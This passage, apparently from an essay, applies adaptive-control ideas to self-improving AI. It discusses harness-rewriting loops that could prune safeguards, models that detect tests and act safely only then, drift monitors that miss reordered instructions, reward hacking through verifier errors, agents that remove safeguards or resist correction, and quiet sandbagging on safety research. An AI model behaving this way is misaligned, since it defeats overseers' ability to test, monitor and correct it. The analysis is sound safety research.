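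Limits on a model's weights have a different weakness. In the scalar control loop, a maximum gain of 10 has a clear meaning. In a neural network, a unit may add up 4,096 weighted inputs. If each input has size 1 and each weight changes by 0.001, the sum typically changes by about 0.06 when the directions are random, but by about 4.1 when all the changes push the same way. Training coordinates its changes to raise the score, so a small limit on every weight doesn't ensure a small change in behaviour. A limit tight enough to ensure that could also prevent much of the useful learning.

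### Changes too small to distinguish from noise

The mathematics of a dead zone applies to any optimizer that learns from noisy measurements. Suppose a system adjusts one parameter by η times the measured slope of its score. The true slope is s, the noise in the measurement has variance v, and L is how fast the slope itself changes. Near a peak in the score, the expected gain from one step is

ηs² − ½Lη²(s² + v).

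With η = 0.1, L = 1 and v = 1, this is positive only if the slope is steeper than about 0.23. When the slope is shallower, the average update lowers the true score, so the system should take smaller steps or stop. A controller has the same problem when its error is small enough for the disturbance to explain it. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) derives a general condition of this kind that also accounts for noise in a system's grading of its own work, but it covers only gains in capability and not safety.

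In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) built a dead zone into a loop in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewrites its harness while its weights stay fixed. Before the loop starts, they score the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varies. This spread, δ, is 1.7 percentage points on coding tasks, and an edit that raises the score by less than δ gets no credit for the gain. They never tune δ, because a smaller value would let the loop raise its score on noise alone.

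An accepted edit must also score at least S* − δ, where S* is the best score so far and δ is 1.7 points. If edits were compared with the current harness instead, 20 rounds could lose a total of 34 points, with no single loss distinguishable from noise. Using the best score limits the total measured loss to 1.7 points.

The limit on text use, by contrast, is set relative to the current harness, so it moves as edits are accepted. An edit that clearly improves the score is allowed at least 10 per cent more text than the current harness uses, and these increases can compound. The table gives the results on professional office and legal tasks.

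| Harness | Score on tasks used for selection | Average on three other benchmarks | Text processed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million tokens |
| Evolved without the repairs | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Evolved with the repairs | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The trade-off resembles the one in adaptive control. The repairs lowered the score that the optimizer was working on and improved performance elsewhere.

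But these rules could work against safeguards. When the change in score is within δ, an edit gets credit for saving tokens, so deleting a safety check that uses tokens and rarely affects the score would earn credit. RRSI also marks parts of the harness for pruning if recent edits to them have brought no measured gain, and these could include a safeguard added in an earlier round. Xia and colleagues measured only capability, so their results don't show whether safeguards would survive. A dead zone protects against accidental gains in the score, but a safeguard that really lowers the score needs separate protection.

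### Probing for rare dangers

The mechanism behind persistent excitation carries over, because a system cannot learn about a danger that never appears in its data. Suppose an agent has lost its rule against misusing other users' passwords, comes across one once in 1,000 tasks, and misuses it half the time. The first misuse would come after about 2,000 ordinary tasks on average, but after about two if testers planted a password in every task.

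The formula for how much variation is enough does not carry over. It holds only for linear plants, and it would require 4 billion frequencies for a network with 8 billion parameters. Developers need tests that would expose a loss of safety, including tests that switch off one safeguard to check its backups, but they don't need to identify every parameter. Nobody has a formula that shows when such a set of tests is complete.

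Probing also becomes less informative if the system can tell a test from real use. An aircraft bends the same way whether or not engineers are testing it, but a language model may notice signs in the text of a test that the situation is artificial and behave differently.

Suppose a model would act unsafely in 10 per cent of real cases, but detects 95 per cent of tests and always acts safely in those. It would then fail only 0.5 per cent of tests. A set of 100 tests would have a 39 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure, compared with nearly 100 per cent if the model could not detect tests.

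A model that considers whether it is being tested may, in the worst case, behave better because of that suspicion. It may also behave similarly in tests and real work if it has the same suspicion in both. Either way, testers cannot assume, as control engineers could, that a test leaves the behaviour unchanged.

### Monitoring drift

Developers can also measure how far a system has moved from its starting point and stop it at a threshold. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. An index compared each new answer with the original, weighting meaning at 0.38, the overall distribution of answers at 0.29, format at 0.21 and vocabulary at 0.12. They set the process to stop if the index passed 0.44, a threshold learned from 18 other tasks.

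Like using a fixed anchor, measuring from the original answer is sound because many small changes add up in the measurement instead of each looking negligible. Scores rose from 0.67 to 0.80 for code and from 0.69 to 0.81 for mathematics, while the index averaged 0.32 and 0.33 respectively. On questions testing truthfulness, scores rose only from 0.68 to 0.70. The index averaged 0.35 on those questions, well below the threshold, yet a separate check found that the answers broke the researchers' rules 170 times, usually by making things up.

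A small change in wording can matter far more than such an index suggests. "Ask the owner, then delete the file" and "delete the file, then ask the owner" contain the same words in the same format, so the vocabulary and format parts of the index would add nothing. The meaning part would add only 0.19 even if it rated the two as completely unrelated, and the remaining part would then have to reach 0.86 to set off the alarm. Yet turning a harmless answer into a list could raise the index considerably.

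The experiment is also weak evidence that monitoring keeps a self-improving system safe. The model's weights never changed, and there was no comparison run without the monitor. The paper gives two different convergence rates, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent, for the same 173 of 189 tasks. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index would not reveal a problem already in the original model, and warn that human oversight may fail with very capable or deceptive systems.

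### An unknown plant and no fixed safe set

Proofs in adaptive control allow for much ignorance about a plant, but they still require some knowledge of it. Engineers may not know the plant's parameters, but they know roughly what kind of equation it follows and can often set bounds on the parameters. The theorem of Matsutani and colleagues, for example, requires limits on the feedback gains and on how strongly the hidden dynamics respond. Nobody has a comparable equation for how a coding agent will behave after its next 20 rewrites, so the theorem can't be applied to it.

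Sheth and colleagues describe the problem in open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing new kinds of output. They count an output as safe if observers, given what they know at the time, expect its harm to be below a threshold. Later outputs can be unlike anything the observers have seen, so a safety judgement that was reasonable earlier may not apply to them. A robot arm that learns a new movement still obeys the same mechanics, but an agent that learns to write and run programs may gain kinds of action that its original envelope did not cover.

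*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes cybernetics, the general science of control and communication, as a foundation for AI agents. It treats the agent's current text as the state of the system, the language model as the regulator, and the results of the agent's actions as the feedback. This comparison is useful for finding missing feedback, as when an agent ignores an error message and repeats its plan. It does not supply the bounds that a stability proof needs.

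One of Wang and colleagues' principles also shows how the picture can mislead. They describe a fast loop that keeps an agent's goal within an acceptable region and a slow loop that redraws the region after repeated violations. If an agent keeps reaching its spending limit, the limit may be too low for the task, or the agent may be spending too much. Raising the limit each time would remove the safeguard when it was most needed. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whose work inspired the idea, kept the limits for survival fixed in *Design for a Brain* (1952) and had the slow loop change the organism's behaviour instead. Wang and colleagues do let the slow loop refer the decision to a person, which is safer when the region protects against harm.

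Many control methods also rely on recovering from mistakes. Adaptive conformal inference corrects a margin after a miss, and the Stability Overlay rejects a bad controller after trying it. An agent that publishes a password or deletes the only copy of a file cannot undo the harm by behaving better later. Developers can let it learn from such errors in a sandbox with fake passwords and backed-up files, but that helps only if it behaves the same way outside the sandbox.

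### A score that rewards errors

In AI training, scoring errors can become more common because they improve the model's score, which doesn't happen with disturbances in adaptive control. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studied models whose answers an automatic check either accepts or rejects. The check accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

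Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are correct, 5 per cent are wrong but pass the check, and the check rejects the rest. Both kinds of accepted answer earn the same reward, so under the KL-penalty formula, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If training raises the acceptance rate from 25 to nearly 100 per cent, correct answers rise to about 80 per cent, but undetected errors also quadruple, to about 20 per cent.

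In a real network, answers share parameters, so the ratio can also change. Moya and colleagues split the growth in the odds of an accepted error into two terms. The first depends on how training on correct answers affects errors, and can be positive or negative. The second is a squared quantity multiplied by the current share of errors among accepted answers, so it is never negative, like the squared error that kept raising the controller's gain. This second term tends to grow with the share of errors, so errors can reinforce themselves unless the first term is negative enough to stop them.

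They also prove that no correction based only on the training record can solve the problem, even if the record includes every answer, parameter and gradient. Two groups of answers, A and B, could both pass the check in two possible worlds, one where only A is correct and one where only B is. The records would be identical, so any correction based only on them would be the same in both worlds. A correction that suppresses B would remove errors in the first world but correct answers in the second.

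A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it restricts how far the model moves but not whether it moves towards correct answers or accepted errors. The remedy again requires outside information. Moya and colleagues used audits to check whether some of the accepted answers were correct. In their experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on these partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. This works only if the correction outweighs the reward for errors and the audits are right.

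### Would an agent protect its own safeguards?

An adaptation law follows its equation, but an agent that understands a proposed change to itself might reject one that makes it less safe. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that a rational system will usually try to preserve its goals. In his example, an agent that loves books has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it to enjoy burning them, because its future self would destroy what it now values.

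*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) made the argument precise. An ideally rational agent keeps its goals if it judges the future by its present goals and accounts for how a change would affect its later behaviour. If it judges the future by whatever goals it would have then, it prefers goals that are easy to satisfy. If it ignores how a change would affect its later behaviour, it may alter its goals by accident.

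Suppose a safeguard costs an agent $1 a task, and the agent values avoiding a harm at $1,000. If it estimates that removing the safeguard would cause the harm once in 500 tasks, removal has an expected loss of $2 a task, so the agent keeps the safeguard. This example is an objection to the view that every self-modifying system will use up its safety margin. An agent that cares about safety and understands its safeguards could even add new ones.

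The argument fails if the agent underestimates the risk. If it estimates one harm in 5,000 tasks, the expected loss is only 20 cents, and it removes the safeguard believing that this serves its goals. Agents that learn from long records without accidents are prone to this error. Omohundro himself allows an exception to goal preservation when a system discards parts of its goals that it expects never to need, and a safeguard against rare events is easy to mistake for such a part. He warns that discarding these parts is risky because conditions may change.

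The argument also does not cover limits that the agent does not value. If the agent values avoiding the harm at only $10, a safeguard that prevents one harm in 500 tasks is worth 2 cents per task to it and costs $1. The agent then has a reason to remove the safeguard and to resist anyone who tries to make it care more about the harm, so goal preservation protects bad goals from correction as well as good ones.

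Present AI systems fit the theory only partly. During training, an optimizer changes the weights to raise a score, and the model doesn't approve each update. In a harness loop, the model may propose the edits, but an acceptance gate determines which ones are kept. An agent's values could make it less likely to propose a dangerous edit, which may be why DeepSeek seldom deleted safety rules outright in the free-rewriting loops. However, those values cannot make the gate reject a dangerous edit if the gate doesn't test for that danger.

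### AI systems that do safety research

Developers may also use AI systems to find and repair failures in other AI systems. If people can reliably measure a failure, such as an agent's misuse of planted passwords, a stronger optimizer should widen the safety margin, because it can try many repairs and measure which ones reduce misuse.

Judging which research is worth doing is harder, because it may take years to show that a new safeguard is useful. Suppose developers use another AI system to judge pairs of proposals, and it picks the better one 60 per cent of the time. In 100 choices, it would get only about ten more right than a coin toss. If developers then trained the AI researcher to write proposals that this judge prefers, proposals that persuade the judge without being better could become more common, like the accepted errors that Moya and colleagues studied.

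An AI doing research might also do worse work on safety without admitting it. A poor result alone would not reveal this, because the task may simply be hard. Testers could give the model the same 100 coding tasks twice, described once as safety research and once as capabilities work. If it completed 15 when they were described as safety research and 30 when they were described as capabilities work, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison is a form of excitation, because it varies the stated purpose while keeping the work the same. But it works only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

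Even a model with good values could have this problem. It might have reasonable doubts about a task, such as training another model to evade a monitor, and either refuse openly or quietly do poor work. People would know that something was wrong only if it refused openly.

Outside evaluators can provide measurements that neither the model nor its developer fully controls. Their independence depends on the terms of their access. A developer keeps some control over the measurements if it decides what the evaluators may test, or if it can edit or delay their reports.

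Such evaluators, like the audits that Moya and colleagues used, can find errors that the training record does not show. But while a projection limit takes effect automatically, an evaluator's report protects the margin only if somebody acts on it before the next version goes into use.
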